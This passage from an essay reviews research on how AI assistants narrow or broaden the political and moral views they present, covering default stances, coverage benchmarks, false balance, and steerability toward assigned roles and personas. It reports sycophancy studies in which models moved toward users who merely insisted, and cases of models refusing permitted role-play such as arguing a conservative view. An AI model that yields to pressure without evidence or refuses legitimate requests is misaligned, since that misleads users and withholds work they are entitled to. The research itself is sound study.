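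Two default answers can take the same stance, such as supporting action on climate change, and still propose completely different actions. Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026), in *Narrowing the Horizon*, asked base and post-trained models from eight families for the best way to deal with climate change, using 64 wordings and sampling each 50 times. They sorted the proposals into 48 topics. Post-training made renewable energy much more common and made alternative economic systems, social and political change, and nuclear power less common. The odds that a large post-trained model mentioned renewable energy were about 45 times the odds for a small base model. For example, if the small base model mentioned it in 10% of its answers, the large post-trained model would mention it in about 83%.

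The same thing happened when the researchers asked about poverty and homelessness. Large post-trained models brought up universal basic income and retraining more often than small base models did, and reform of landlords' practices less often. Some of this narrowing could be due to the questions, which asked for the "best" or "most promising" solution and, in the researchers' example, for a single sentence. A sensible adviser wouldn't normally answer such a question by picking at random from 48 topics. The direction of the shifts also varies, since newer commercial models mentioned nuclear power much more often than the post-trained open models did. The study compared the assistants with base models, so it can't show whether the assistants were narrower than people.

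Yang and colleagues did compare models with people, but on creative tasks. Besides uses for a rope, they collected Harry Potter fan fiction. There, 46.7% of the human passages had a close match among the models' texts, while 88.5% had one in a fresh sample of human writing. The models mostly matched typical passages and more often missed those with characters from outside the Harry Potter books or with fragmentary prose. If the same pattern holds for opinions, unusual ones would be the first to disappear from a model's defaults, but fan fiction alone is not enough evidence for that.

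### Do different developers' models take the same side?

A narrow default would matter less if each company's model had a different one, because a user could then ask a second assistant. In late 2024 this would have helped little. Röttger and colleagues compared the mix of stances between every pair of their eight models, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence (the square of the Jensen-Shannon distance). Averaged over all issues, the divergence was at most 0.02 for every pair, on a scale from 0 to 1. The models disagreed most clearly on Chinese politics, where Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, was more favourable to China's political system than the others.

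Pooling models didn't help much in the creative tasks either. When Yang and colleagues combined the outputs of several models, each additional model produced few of the human responses that the earlier ones had missed. The pool still covered less than a single, smaller sample of people.

The evidence from 2026 is more mixed. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026), in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, adapted IssueBench to the Swedish election of September 2026. They gave six assistants 77 writing tasks on each of 107 policy proposals. Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral tended to support the same proposals. ChatGPT differed mainly by staying neutral most of the time on 77 of the 107 proposals. Grok took a different side on several questions about migration, crime and gender. For example, it favoured making health and school staff report undocumented migrants, while the other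 five were on average neutral.

These assistants also had less consistent defaults than the models in the earlier study. Four of the six had a majority category on 46% to 55% of the proposals. On whether Sweden should introduce a third legal gender, Grok wrote 12 texts in favour, 37 against and 25 that were neutral, and refused three times. The type of text evidently affected which side it took. The two studies used different issues, languages and models, so this doesn't prove that defaults have widened since 2024. At least one of the "neutral" Swedish prompts also wasn't neutral in the ordinary sense. It asked for an essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, which most writers would take as a request to argue for it. Such wording probably helps to explain why no model had a majority against any proposal.

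Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, found more open disagreement among nine models, which often took opposing stances on several of 24 politically sensitive issues. On disputes between countries, the models also tended to favour the side whose language the prompt was in. So models from different developers agree on a lot but not on everything, and how similar they look depends heavily on the choice of issues. None of these studies traces the agreement to a cause. Models might converge because they were trained on one another's feedback or on the same web pages.

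### How much depends on the question's format?

Multiple-choice surveys make a model's answers easy to compare with polls, but they force the model to choose. The models that Santurkar and colleagues tested rarely refused, with rates as low as 1–2% for the post-trained ones. Current assistants can be far more reluctant in conversation. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026), Claude declined to take a position on abortion in 92% of its answers, compared with 7% for GPT. On Catalan independence, Claude declined in 96% and GPT in none, while neither ever declined on climate change. A multiple-choice test that leaves out refusals would give Claude a stance on abortion that its users would seldom see.

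A model's stance can also depend on how a question is worded. People may call the same tax an inheritance tax or a death tax, and a model's answer may reflect the attitude that comes with the name. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) tested seven open models with pairs of questions that differed only in contested terms like these. The change of wording reversed the model's stance in 24.0% of the multiple-choice pairs but in 9.8% of the free-text pairs.

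These reversals complicate the idea of a narrow default. A model might give 99% to "yes" under one wording and 99% to "no" under another. Each distribution would have almost no entropy, yet users who phrased the question differently would get different answers. A test with a single wording would make such a model look narrower than it is in use. Santurkar and colleagues' results held when they repeated their analysis with other prompt formats and option orders. IssueBench deals with the problem more thoroughly by averaging over a thousand ways of asking. There is also evidence that larger models are fairly stable, as *MillStone* (2025) cites earlier work in which their value judgments were consistent across paraphrases, languages and question types, sometimes more so than people's.

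I would not put much weight on the exact distances in the survey experiments, or on any one model's political position. The finding that assistants concentrate their answers is better supported, because it appears both in survey probabilities and in free text about climate change and poverty, where assistants were compared with base models.

### When is a narrow default a good thing?

Some of the narrowing is desirable. Peter and colleagues point out that post-training is supposed to make answers less toxic, more accurate and more relevant, and that each of these shrinks the range of likely outputs. Base models also produce a lot of irrelevant text, so to avoid counting it as diversity, Peter and colleagues compared only the climate solutions that each answer mentioned. They still found narrowing, so the removal of irrelevant text can't fully explain it. Some of the missing solutions may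 still have been bad ones, which someone has to judge topic by topic.

Making a model's sampling more random is a poor remedy for narrow answers. Yang and colleagues raised the temperature, the setting that controls how often a model picks less likely words, and the models' coverage of the uses people suggest for an object rose from 21% to 50%. But the share of the models' answers within the human range fell from 97% to 92%, and a new sample of people would still have covered far more.

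A stronger argument for a narrow default is that an assistant that matched a divided public would tell one voter to support a policy and the next to oppose it, giving neither a reason to trust its advice. Santurkar and colleagues themselves say that exactly matching US opinion may not be desirable, and that developers should not treat their test as a target. But the argument about trust only supports a predictable default, not one that predictably leans to one side.

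Developers mostly instruct their models to be reserved about sharing opinions. In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic tells Claude to offer balanced perspectives where relevant and to be wary of actively promoting its own views. Because Claude talks with so many people, Anthropic reasons, nudging them could affect society far more than one person doing the same, and could lead to "a homogenization of views". Claude may still share its views or say that something is false. Anthropic also condemns deliberately vague answers given to avoid controversy, and asks Claude to be "diplomatically honest rather than dishonestly diplomatic". A persuasive essay written at a user's request doesn't count as dishonest, even if Claude would not endorse it.

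OpenAI has a comparable document, the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists the rules in an earlier version. Among them, the model should "assume an objective point of view" and present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum, and no topic is off limits, apart from a separate set of firm restrictions. Both companies thus want a reserved default but leave room for one-sided writing.

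An assistant that followed these rules perfectly would do badly on a test of distributional pluralism, as the survey model would in the car-free streets example. ChatGPT's frequent neutrality in the Swedish study is consistent with OpenAI's rules, but the study can't show that the rules caused it. Claude also uses Anthropic's constitution when it ranks possible responses for training. Model-written feedback could therefore help make default answers more reserved, but the studies above don't test this.

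The Swedish study also can't show how informative ChatGPT's neutral texts were, because its neutral category combines balanced texts with plain descriptions and texts whose stance is unclear.

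## Do a model's answers leave out reasonable views?

A neutral answer about compulsory voting can set out half a dozen arguments or none, so researchers have to check for particular views to find out what it omits. Lake and colleagues compared Llama 2 with the assistant built on it. The assistant's answers to controversial questions were more alike, but individual answers were much longer and more often presented both sides.

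### Were the missing ideas worth keeping?

Lake and colleagues also checked whether the base model's answers contained anything useful that the assistant's answers left out. They used 50 open-ended questions, such as who was the greatest woman in history. For each of the assistant's answers they collected five from the base model, and GPT-4 rated how helpful each base answer was and how much of it the assistant's answer already contained. The base answers with a lot of new content were mostly unhelpful, and the helpful ones mostly repeated things the assistant had included. On this evidence, post-training removes unhelpful content and gathers the remaining ideas into one long answer.

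The analysis is convincing about junk but less so about opinions. It used GPT-4 to judge both what was missing and what was helpful, so if GPT-4 underrates an unfamiliar argument, the loss of that argument counts as quality control. Most of the 50 questions were also requests for information or advice rather than for a political view.

The evidence on controversies also depends on GPT-4, which labelled the stance of each answer. Its "both" label is coarse, and an answer labelled "both" isn't always better. For example, one of the questions was whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's Ark.

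The extra breadth may not have needed much training. When the base model was given three sample questions with answers written by people, its answers to the controversies grew from 37 words to 203, and GPT-4's rating of their depth rose from 1.5 to 3.2 out of 5, compared with 4.5 for the assistant. So the base model could already write fuller answers, and post-training seems to have made it do so by default. If the Llama 2 assistants did learn from human feedback, post-training can have this effect without a model as the judge. But the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the preference labels from that of the example answers.

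### Asking the people who hold the views

Poole-Dayan and colleagues considered yes-or-no questions unsuitable for a benchmark and built OvertonBench, which gets its list of views from people. They recruited 1,208 Americans who matched the census on age, gender and ethnicity and were representative by political party. Of the 60 questions, 15 were political and the rest covered subjects such as family, work and religion. Each participant answered three. For each question, participants wrote a short statement of their view, rated how well eight models' answers represented it, and voted on at least ten statements by other people.

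An algorithm used the votes to group people who tended to agree and disagree with the same statements, choosing the number of groups separately for each question. The groups seem to reflect real differences of opinion. On average, people approved of 85% of the statements they voted on from their own group and 49% of those from other groups. Each group counts as one view, and an answer represents that view if the group rates it at least 4 out of 5 on average.

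On gun control, the answer from OpenAI's o4-mini represented two of the six views, and the other seven models' answers represented none. Results on some of the other political questions show how far the equal count of views and the weighted count can diverge:

| Question | Views found | Model | Views represented | Participants holding them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia as an ally | 8 | DeepSeek V3 | 6 | 90% |
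| Russia as an ally | 8 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4 | 7% |
| Death penalty | 9 | o4-mini | 6 | 46% |
| Death penalty | 9 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2 | 3% |
| Firing government workers | 19 | DeepSeek R1 | 7 | 80% |

Claude's answer about Russia represented half of the views but only 7% of the people. Reporting only the first figure, which counts every view equally, would make the answer look moderately broad.

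Over all 60 questions, the models scored between 0.35 and 0.41 on the equal count, above the 0.17 that answers representing exactly one view per question would have scored. On the weighted count, answers representing only the largest group would have scored 0.52, and only DeepSeek V3 beat that. The other seven models evidently often failed to represent even the most common view. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that people in large groups disagree more about whether an answer represents them, which makes it harder for the group's average rating to reach 4.

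No model had the highest coverage on every subject. On the political questions, o4-mini had the highest coverage and DeepSeek V3 the lowest. On the other 45 questions, DeepSeek V3 had the highest coverage, and o4-mini had the lowest on the weighted count. A test of political questions alone would therefore be a poor guide to how a model handles other subjects, such as raising children.

The researchers later used a model to predict how people would rate three newer systems on the political questions. Grok 4 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.35 and 0.33, close to o4-mini's 0.36, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.19, the lowest of the eleven models. All eleven date from 2025 or earlier.

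### How low is a score of 0.4?

The test is strict, so a model can score 0.4 without omitting most of what the public thinks. An answer can state someone's argument and still get a 3 from that person if the argument fills only one sentence out of ten. A supporter of much stricter gun laws may not feel represented by an answer that gives equal space to the Second Amendment. The score measures whether people feel represented, which is harder to achieve than mentioning their views. The study also has no answers by skilled human writers for comparison. When a question has 19 views, nobody knows how many a good essay of ordinary length could represent, but the number is probably well below 19.

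Some of the views are also very rare. Each question had about 60 participants, so 19 groups would average about three people each. On diversity programmes, the only view that Claude's answer represented was held by one participant (1.7%). That is not a significant swath of the population, so the view would need suggestive evidence behind it to count as reasonable. The weighted score mostly avoids this problem and still averaged only 0.48, so there is probably a real shortfall, but its size is uncertain.

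A user could try asking several assistants. If a view counts as represented when any of the eight answers represents it, coverage rises to 0.69, or 0.77 on the weighted count, which is much higher than for any single model. Part of the gain may be luck, because eight answers give a very small group eight chances to produce a high rating. Even so, almost a third of the views were not represented in any answer, and few users would read eight answers to find the views that were.

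OvertonBench is consistent with the finding about Llama 2, because it compares models' answers with the public's views, while the Llama 2 study compares an assistant with its base model. Post-training can broaden a model's answers and still leave them much narrower than public opinion. For example, if a base model's answer represents one of the six views on gun control and the assistant's represents two, the assistant has doubled the coverage but still misses four views. OvertonBench can't show whether post-training broadened the answers of its eight models, because it tested no base models. Neither study isolates the effect of model-written feedback.

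### Neutral answers can be narrow

Developers who worry about political bias often aim for neutrality. However, Poole-Dayan and colleagues found a correlation of −0.41 between coverage and neutrality, which suggests that neutral answers often don't cover a broad range of views. The neutrality ratings come from an earlier study, Model Slant, in which people compared pairs of answers and judged which political side the answers favoured.

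The correlation depends heavily on one model. o4-mini had both the highest coverage and the largest perceived slant, and the published scores of the other six models give a correlation close to zero. Sakhawat and colleagues call the correlation proof that pluralism isn't reducible to safe, centrist answers. A correlation that depends so heavily on one model can't prove that, much less show that developers must sacrifice neutrality to get coverage.

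People judged Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 to be about equally neutral, but coverage of the political questions was 0.23 for Claude and 0.31 for DeepSeek. A reader who expects two sides might see bias in a broad answer that includes a socialist and a libertarian argument. A feedback model that rewards neutrality may therefore leave coverage unchanged or lower it.

### When the user has already taken a side

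OvertonBench's questions don't reveal what the user thinks, but real users often do. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* tests what happens then, using a method called PluralEval and about 1,200 threads from three Reddit forums, one each on economics, politics and personal conflicts. A model splits the comments into single opinions and groups those that make the same point, which gives a list of views for each thread. The researchers then ask the model under test for several opinions in one answer, such as ten opinions people might have about a situation.

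When the prompt also states the user's belief, the answers leave out more of the opposing views. Omitting them here is more serious than in an ordinary answer because the user has explicitly asked what other people might think. A stated belief also affects how well a model identifies the more popular opinion. In the forum on personal conflicts, GPT-4.1 picked the opinion with more votes in 77.4% of pairs when the prompt was neutral and in 71.2% when it included a belief.

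The list of views comes from Reddit users, who are not a cross-section of the public. Another model decides whether an answer contains a given view, and in a check of 100 decisions, PluralEval's matching model agreed with human judgments 80% of the time. Most of its errors counted a view as present when it wasn't, for example by treating two opinions on the same topic as the same opinion, so the measured coverage is probably somewhat too high. The researchers suspect that preference training causes the narrowing, but they didn't test base models. A peer reviewer suggested comparing models before and after preference training, which the researchers agreed would be valuable but left for later.

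Vishwarupe and colleagues wrote 198 two-part conversations in which a user makes a claim about a contested matter and asks for guidance, then insists on a stronger version of the claim without giving new evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved towards the user's view in 73% of the conversations, and GPT-4o did so in 81% of a subset of 100. In 25% of its first answers and 12% of its second, Claude acknowledged the limits of the perspective it was presenting.

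Some of this agreement was appropriate, because the user's claim was broadly correct in a third of the conversations. The researchers also scripted the user's insistence in advance, so the figures don't show how often models give way in ordinary use. But the lowest scores came from conversations about personal relationships and work, where there was often no fact to check. Several views are likely to be reasonable on such questions.

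The tendency to agree can also come from human feedback. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite research in which human raters, and the models trained on their ratings, sometimes preferred well-written agreement to correct disagreement. A model judge could inherit the same preference.

Different training can also weaken it. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a training method that made a model less flattering on four datasets. One dataset contains two accounts of each personal conflict, one from each side, and a flattering model tells both narrators that they did nothing wrong. The trained model made this mistake less often than any other model compared, and it didn't overcorrect by blaming both narrators. The test measures the model's verdicts, not how many views it mentions, so the improvement might not carry over to coverage.

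### False balance

There is an obvious way to get a perfect coverage score, which is to list every opinion anyone has ever had. The result would be long and often misleading, because it would put fringe claims beside serious ones. Wu and Bodhwani therefore recommend reporting coverage together with a second measure, validity:

validity = (reasonable views in the answer) / (all views in the answer)

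Suppose there are four reasonable views on compulsory voting. One answer presents three of them and nothing else, so its coverage is 0.75 and its validity is 1. Another presents all four along with ten far-fetched claims, so its coverage is 1 but its validity is 4/14, or 0.29. Researchers must merge rewordings of the same view before counting, or repeating a reasonable view could raise an answer's validity.

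OvertonBench measures only coverage, so adding a conspiracy theory to an answer would not reduce its score unless the theory annoyed participants enough to lower their ratings. PluralEval measures both coverage and whether the views included are reasonable, using the information retrieval terms recall and precision.

Validity only partly solves the problem because it ignores emphasis. An answer can have perfect coverage and validity while giving a view held by 2% of people as many words as one held by 60%. The definition of "reasonable" is also so broad that, read literally, it would include a claim scientists have refuted if a third of the public believed it. Developers can exclude such claims on other grounds, but then they are deciding what counts as reasonable.

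Models can also err in the opposite direction and present a disputed matter as settled. *Do LLMs Acknowledge Disputed Facts?* tests four models on 1,139 disputed factual claims from Wikidata, a public database. The right answer for each claim depends on which sources or authorities a person recognises. None of the models reliably acknowledged the dispute, and letting them reason before answering did more harm than good. Training a model to avoid false balance could make this problem worse if the judge can't tell a disputed fact from a settled one.

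### Who decides which views are reasonable?

Wu and Bodhwani point out that a coverage score depends on who proposed the views, who judged them and how disagreements between judges were handled. The studies above differ on all three. OvertonBench relies on about 60 Americans per question, and PluralEval relies on whoever commented in a Reddit thread, so both may miss views that are common elsewhere.

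Even a list of views that comes from people can have some input from a model. Early participants in OvertonBench needed statements to vote on before other people had written any. Poole-Dayan and colleagues therefore had an OpenAI model write eight starting statements for each of the 45 non-political questions, guided by examples of people's answers to other questions. The participants' votes still determined the groups, so the model's effect is probably small.

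Asking hundreds of people to rate every new model's answers is expensive, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested whether Gemini 2.5 Pro could predict their ratings. The model ranking based on its predictions had a correlation of 0.88 with the ranking based on people's ratings, though for each prediction they gave Gemini the participant's own statement and that person's ratings of the other answers to the same question. Gemini's errors differed slightly by political party, and it consistently overrated Claude's answers.

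A model without such help may have more trouble. *PERSPECTRA* (2026), a test built from online debates, reports that current models overestimate how many viewpoints a text contains and misread concessions. Someone who writes "compulsory voting does restrict freedom, but the higher turnout is worth it" holds one view, but a model might count two. If a developer used that model as a judge to reward coverage, an answer could earn points for a view it mentions only to dismiss. Wu and Bodhwani recommend checking automated judges against people, especially on views the judge is unlikely to know well.

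### Training a model to cover more views

A developer can train a model explicitly for coverage. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, did this with small open models and a reward that came almost entirely from other models. They began with a dataset of everyday moral situations. A model had written several perspectives on each situation, and people had later reviewed them. Fu, Son and Bogunovic removed duplicates and had a model add perspectives until every situation had at least five. Another model, Qwen3-14B, wrote example answers to teach the small models to respond with a list of perspectives followed by a summary.

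In the reinforcement learning that followed, the model wrote several answers to each prompt, and training made those with above-average rewards more likely. An answer could earn up to 1.5 points for coverage, up to 0.3 for having perspectives that differed from one another, and up to 0.2 for correct formatting. To measure coverage, a small program compared the meaning of each perspective in the answer with the perspectives in the dataset. It could match each perspective only once, so that a single vague sentence couldn't count as several views.

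The training raised Qwen3-8B's average score from 21.0 to 47.2 out of 100 on the researchers' own test, which estimates how strongly an answer implies each reference perspective. Telling the untrained model to give several perspectives raised its score to only 27.3, and GPT-5.4, a much larger model, scored 39.2 with the same instruction. On an adapted version of OvertonBench, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, the trained model scored 0.43, the untrained model with the instruction scored 0.34, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.44. So the training also helped on unfamiliar questions, but some of the model's advantage was specific to the kind of data it had trained on.

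Fu and colleagues also found that details of the reward mattered a great deal. When they removed the points for distinct perspectives, coverage hardly changed, but the answers kept getting longer during training and became more repetitive. When they raised the weight of those points from a fifth to a third of the weight given to coverage, coverage fell from 54.6 to 48.8 on situations with five reference perspectives.

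Another of their experiments comes closest in this section to isolating the effect of automated feedback. They trained the same 3-billion-parameter model with a cruder scorer, which had no special training for this task and could match several perspectives to the same reference. The resulting model scored 30.1 instead of 54.6, which was worse than the 33.2 the original model scored when simply told to give several perspectives. Whether the training helped therefore depended largely on the quality of the scorer. But the experiment only compares two automated scorers, so it can't show whether human feedback would have done better.

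The results show that model-written feedback can broaden a model's answers when the feedback rewards coverage. A general-purpose judge that rewards balanced answers might have a similar effect, though it would have no list of views to check them against.

The reward also has no equivalent of validity, so an answer with all five reference perspectives and five distinct invented ones would get full marks for both coverage and distinctness. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their data may favour the values of majority groups, and the trained models may then do so too. They compared some automated ratings with human ratings, but for qualities such as clarity and depth. Programs and models produce the coverage scores, so these scores can't show whether the people who hold these views would feel represented by the new answers.

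## Can a model still represent other views when asked?

An assistant may still be able to present a view on request that it leaves out of its unprompted answers. The debating student knows there is a case against compulsory voting and only needs the model to make it well. A user can ask for another view in at least three ways, and post-training seems to affect them differently.

A student could tell a model to argue against compulsory voting. The instruction supplies the conclusion, so the model only has to know the arguments and follow the instruction. The student could instead ask what a conservative farmer would say about it. The model then has to work out the conclusion too, and conservative farmers don't all agree. Or the student could paste in ten opinions by a local councillor and ask what the councillor would think of compulsory voting. No label describes the councillor's politics,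 so the model has to infer an outlook from the examples and set aside what it would otherwise expect.

Researchers use "steerability" for all three abilities. In each case, a model can change its answer without doing what the user asked. Suppose a student asks a model that normally supports compulsory voting for a speech against it, and the model gives a lukewarm, neutral reply. The instruction changed the model's answer, but the reply still doesn't argue against compulsory voting.

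### Arguing a side on instruction

Post-training teaches a model to do what its users ask instead of just continuing their text, which is a good reason to expect it to improve steerability.

Current assistants respond to plain instructions. Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, gave a 70-item political questionnaire to seven commercial models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.3. Each model answered it ten times with no assigned role and ten times in each of 12 political roles. Each role was a paragraph describing the model's beliefs in moderate, stronger or radical terms. The role explained about 88% of the variance in economic scores and 93% in social scores, while the choice of model explained less than 3%. The first two figures are high partly because the chosen roles were far apart. But the models could have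 refused or stayed neutral, and they rarely did. Neutral answers fell from 38% by default to 2% in the most radical left-wing role, and the models refused only about 1% of the time when the prompt explicitly allowed it.

Models can also argue an assigned side persuasively. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) describes experiments in which models instructed to argue a position moved people towards it, whichever side it was on, while models that discussed the topic naturally had no clear effect. A debating student could therefore get a persuasive speech against compulsory voting, but it may not contain the arguments that real opponents care about.

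It's harder to say how faithful the answers to the questionnaire were. In the most radical economic roles, the models finished about 8 points from the left-wing end of the economic scale and 11 points from the right-wing end. They moved an average of 38 points from their defaults when the role was left-wing and 52 points when it was right-wing, but six of the seven had started on the left and so had further to move to reach the right. Because distance moved alone would make the models look easier to steer to the right, Bućan and colleagues recommend reporting both how far a model moves and how close it gets to the target.

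Even the second measure doesn't quite capture fidelity, because it compares a model's answers with the end of a scale rather than with the answers of people who hold the view. Five of the seven models gave less left-wing economic answers in the radical role than in the stronger-than-moderate one. Something in their training might steer them away from extreme positions. But some of the shift could also be accurate, because a revolutionary might reject a mild reform that a social democrat would welcome. The researchers would need answers from actual revolutionaries to tell the difference. The questionnaire also made models pick one of five labels, so it doesn't measure how well they would argue for their choices.

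### Unwilling or unable?

A model may refuse to argue a position because its developers trained it to refuse or, as Kabir, Esterling and Dong (2025) suggested in *Beyond the Surface*, because it lacks the knowledge to argue it. They proposed a property called "ideological depth", which combines how reliably a model follows political instructions with how rich its internal representations of politics are.

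*When Models Refuse* (Kabir, 2025), a later version of the study, compares two small assistants, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Google's Gemma 2 9B. Each responded to 126 political statements in its usual manner, as a liberal, and as a conservative. Gemma handled both roles, but Llama often refused to answer as a conservative, especially on divisive social topics. Kabir then shifted the models' internal activity in a conservative direction instead of using instructions. Gemma's answers became steadily more conservative, while the main effect on Llama was more refusals.

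To look for a cause, Kabir used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many patterns called features. The average statement activated 7.3 times as many features in Gemma as in Llama. When Kabir disabled 71 of Gemma's most important political features, Gemma began to refuse often too.

So a refusal can result from a missing ability, which counts against reading every refusal as a developer's policy. Llama's refusals may still have another cause, since Llama could have fewer political features and also have learned to avoid conservative roles. Kabir acknowledges that disabling Gemma's political features may have damaged some of its other abilities, and a comparison of two models can't establish a general rule.

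A model can also fail without refusing. The models in *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) almost always answered political questions when assigned a role, and their failures were answers in the wrong direction. Longer role descriptions helped the larger models reach more extreme economic positions but made no difference to models with fewer than 8 billion parameters. This also looks more like a limit on ability than a policy of refusing, because a merely cautious small model would have little reason to answer wrongly.

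Weller and Barkett (2026), in *Whose Alignment?*, found a case in which it is very hard to tell unwillingness from inability. They tested whether a model could adopt an organisation's way of making decisions. They estimated how much weight the organisation had given to each fact in its past decisions, then told the models which facts were strong, moderate or weak indicators. They then estimated the models' own weights and measured how similar the two sets were. The measure is 1 if the weights are in the same proportions, 0 if they are unrelated and negative if they tend to oppose each other.

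For European Court of Human Rights decisions about fair trials, the instructions raised the similarity from −0.21 to about 0.70 for GPT-5.4-nano and from −0.06 to about 0.63 for Claude Haiku 4.5. For old German decisions about consumer credit, none of the five models got above 0.21. The models relied more on legitimate facts, such as the applicant's checking account, but four of the five gave less weight than before to whether the applicant was a foreign worker, even though this had influenced the original decisions.

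This result suggests that the models resisted discrimination, but they may have been unable to apply the policy. Weller and Barkett leave both possibilities open. Without instructions, the models judged only 44% to 54% of the cases correctly, while a simple statistical model judged 71.5% correctly. If the models did resist, their failure to follow the policy was probably a good thing, so a developer can't just aim for the highest possible steerability.

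### Unusual combinations of views

Speaking for a kind of person is harder than arguing an assigned side, because a description such as "liberal" suggests many opinions that a particular liberal may not hold. Liu, Diab and Fried (2024) ran an early test of this in *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*. They used American survey data to build simple personas, each combining a demographic trait with an opinion. Some combinations were typical, such as a liberal who wants a path to citizenship for undocumented immigrants, and others were unusual, such as a liberal who supports more military spending. Models wrote statements from each persona's point of view, and GPT-4 judged whether each statement supported the persona's opinion, in close agreement with human judgments.

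On average, the models expressed the opinion stated in the prompt 9.7 percentage points less often for unusual personas than for typical ones. On political topics, they did so 92.5% of the time for typical personas and 75.9% for unusual ones. They sometimes wrote what a stereotypical liberal would say even though the prompt stated the opposite opinion.

This kind of stereotyping misrepresents the specific person whose views the user described, even when the stereotype is true of most liberals. Such mixed views aren't rare either. In the survey data, 44.5% of Americans who called themselves liberal or conservative held at least one of the ten beliefs most strongly associated with the other side.

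Liu, Diab and Fried also compared models at different stages of post-training. Tulu 2 is a family of open assistants built on Llama 2. One version had learned only from example answers, and another had gone through preference training with DPO as well. The table gives the share of statements with the right opinion for political personas, and the average difference in meaning between statements written for the same persona on any topic:

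| Model | Typical personas | Unusual personas | Variety of statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 2 7B, example answers only | 90.0% | 63.8% | 0.522 |
| Tulu 2 7B, with preference training | 93.5% | 69.5% | 0.431 |
| Tulu 2 70B, example answers only | 86.3% | 75.6% | 0.535 |
| Tulu 2 70B, with preference training | 90.6% | 81.5% | 0.478 |

Preference training made both models more steerable, even towards the unusual personas. Liu and colleagues attribute this to better instruction following, so the optimistic argument about post-training holds here. But most of the gap between typical and unusual personas remained, and the statements became more alike. A user would get the requested opinion more often, but with less variation. Both stages are part of post-training, and the researchers didn't vary who or what supplied the preferences, so the comparison is only indirect evidence about model-written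 feedback.

The models in this experiment are old, but newer ones still have trouble with unusual combinations of views. In Bućan and colleagues' study, answers clustered in two regions, one economically left-wing and socially progressive, the other right-wing and traditional. Few answers were both left-wing and traditional, or both right-wing and progressive. In two smaller tests, the researchers asked for these combinations, and the models still drifted towards the familiar ones. A user who wants to hear from a socialist with traditional views on the family may get a more socially progressive one instead. Asking another company's model may not help much, because when the seven models were given the same role, they tended to change their answers to the same questions.

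The test may explain some of this weakness. *Navigating the digital spectrum* points out that the scoring of political questionnaires may not match how models combine "authoritarian" and "left". But Liu and colleagues found the same weakness in free text about single opinions, which didn't involve questionnaire scores.

### Differences within a group

Even if a model gets a group's typical opinion right, it may give that opinion to every member. Shi and Haupt (2026), in *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, tested this on philosophers, who are known for disagreeing. They collected the profiles of 277 philosophers, including their specialisms and where and when they took their doctorates. They asked models to answer 100 philosophical questions as each philosopher, and compared the results with the philosophers' own published answers.

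When GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated philosophers, their answers varied less than the real philosophers' answers. On a scale from 0 (reject) to 1 (accept), the average variance of answers to a question was 0.062 for the philosophers, 0.043 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.026 for GPT-5.1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave all the simulated philosophers the same answer on ten of the questions. The models also exaggerated the connection between specialisms and opinions. In a survey of 1,785 philosophers, specialists in ancient philosophy were 26 percentage points more likely than others to favour an Aristotelian account of practical reason. In the models' answers, the average difference was 69 points.

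A model can be right to connect a specialism with an opinion. About 78% of specialists in the philosophy of religion accept theism, a far higher share than among other philosophers, and GPT-5.1 reproduced this accurately. To represent specialists accurately, a model also has to get the strength of each connection right.

Part of the problem comes from asking for one answer per person. Suppose 60% of specialists hold a view and 40% of other philosophers do. A model that had these percentages exactly right, and gave the most likely answer for each person, would assign the view to every specialist and to no other philosopher. The 20-point difference between the groups would become 100 points, and all variation among specialists would disappear. Shi and Haupt set the models' temperature to zero, which encourages such answers because a model then chooses its most likely words.

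*Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026), a study of simulated survey respondents in Taiwan, supports this explanation. It compares the variation in three language models' answers with the variation in people's. On support for a strong leader, the ratio was between 0.32 and 0.46. A random forest, a standard statistical method that doesn't use a language model, did even worse, at 0.20. On feelings about one of the main political parties, the models' ratios were between 0.83 and 1.09, so they kept nearly all the variation. Any method's best guesses will look alike when the profiles contain little relevant information, and knowing which party people support helps a great deal in predicting their feelings about a party but much less in predicting their support for a strong leader.

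It is harder to explain a connection as a best guess when it doesn't exist among people. Four of Shi and Haupt's models made philosophers of biology about 43 points more likely than others to take a biological view of personal identity, whereas the large survey reports no significant difference. The models seem to have relied on the similarity between the words "biology" and "biological". Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, found a related problem when models simulate the general public. They gave demographic personas to 28 models, compared the answers on 52 attitudes with those in a large American survey, and found that the models did not reproduce how people's beliefs fit together.

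Shi and Haupt also trained Llama 3.1 8B on philosophers' answers from 2009, using DPO. The preferred answer in each pair was a philosopher's real position and the rejected one was its opposite. Afterwards, the links between answers to different questions were closer in strength to those in the human data. But the average variance of the answers fell from 0.042 to 0.028, and on 15 questions every simulated philosopher gave the same answer. Preference training can therefore make a simulated group's answers less varied even when the preferences come from people's own opinions. The experiment used one small model and 3,434 training examples, so it's hard to know how general this result is.

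### Learning an outlook from examples

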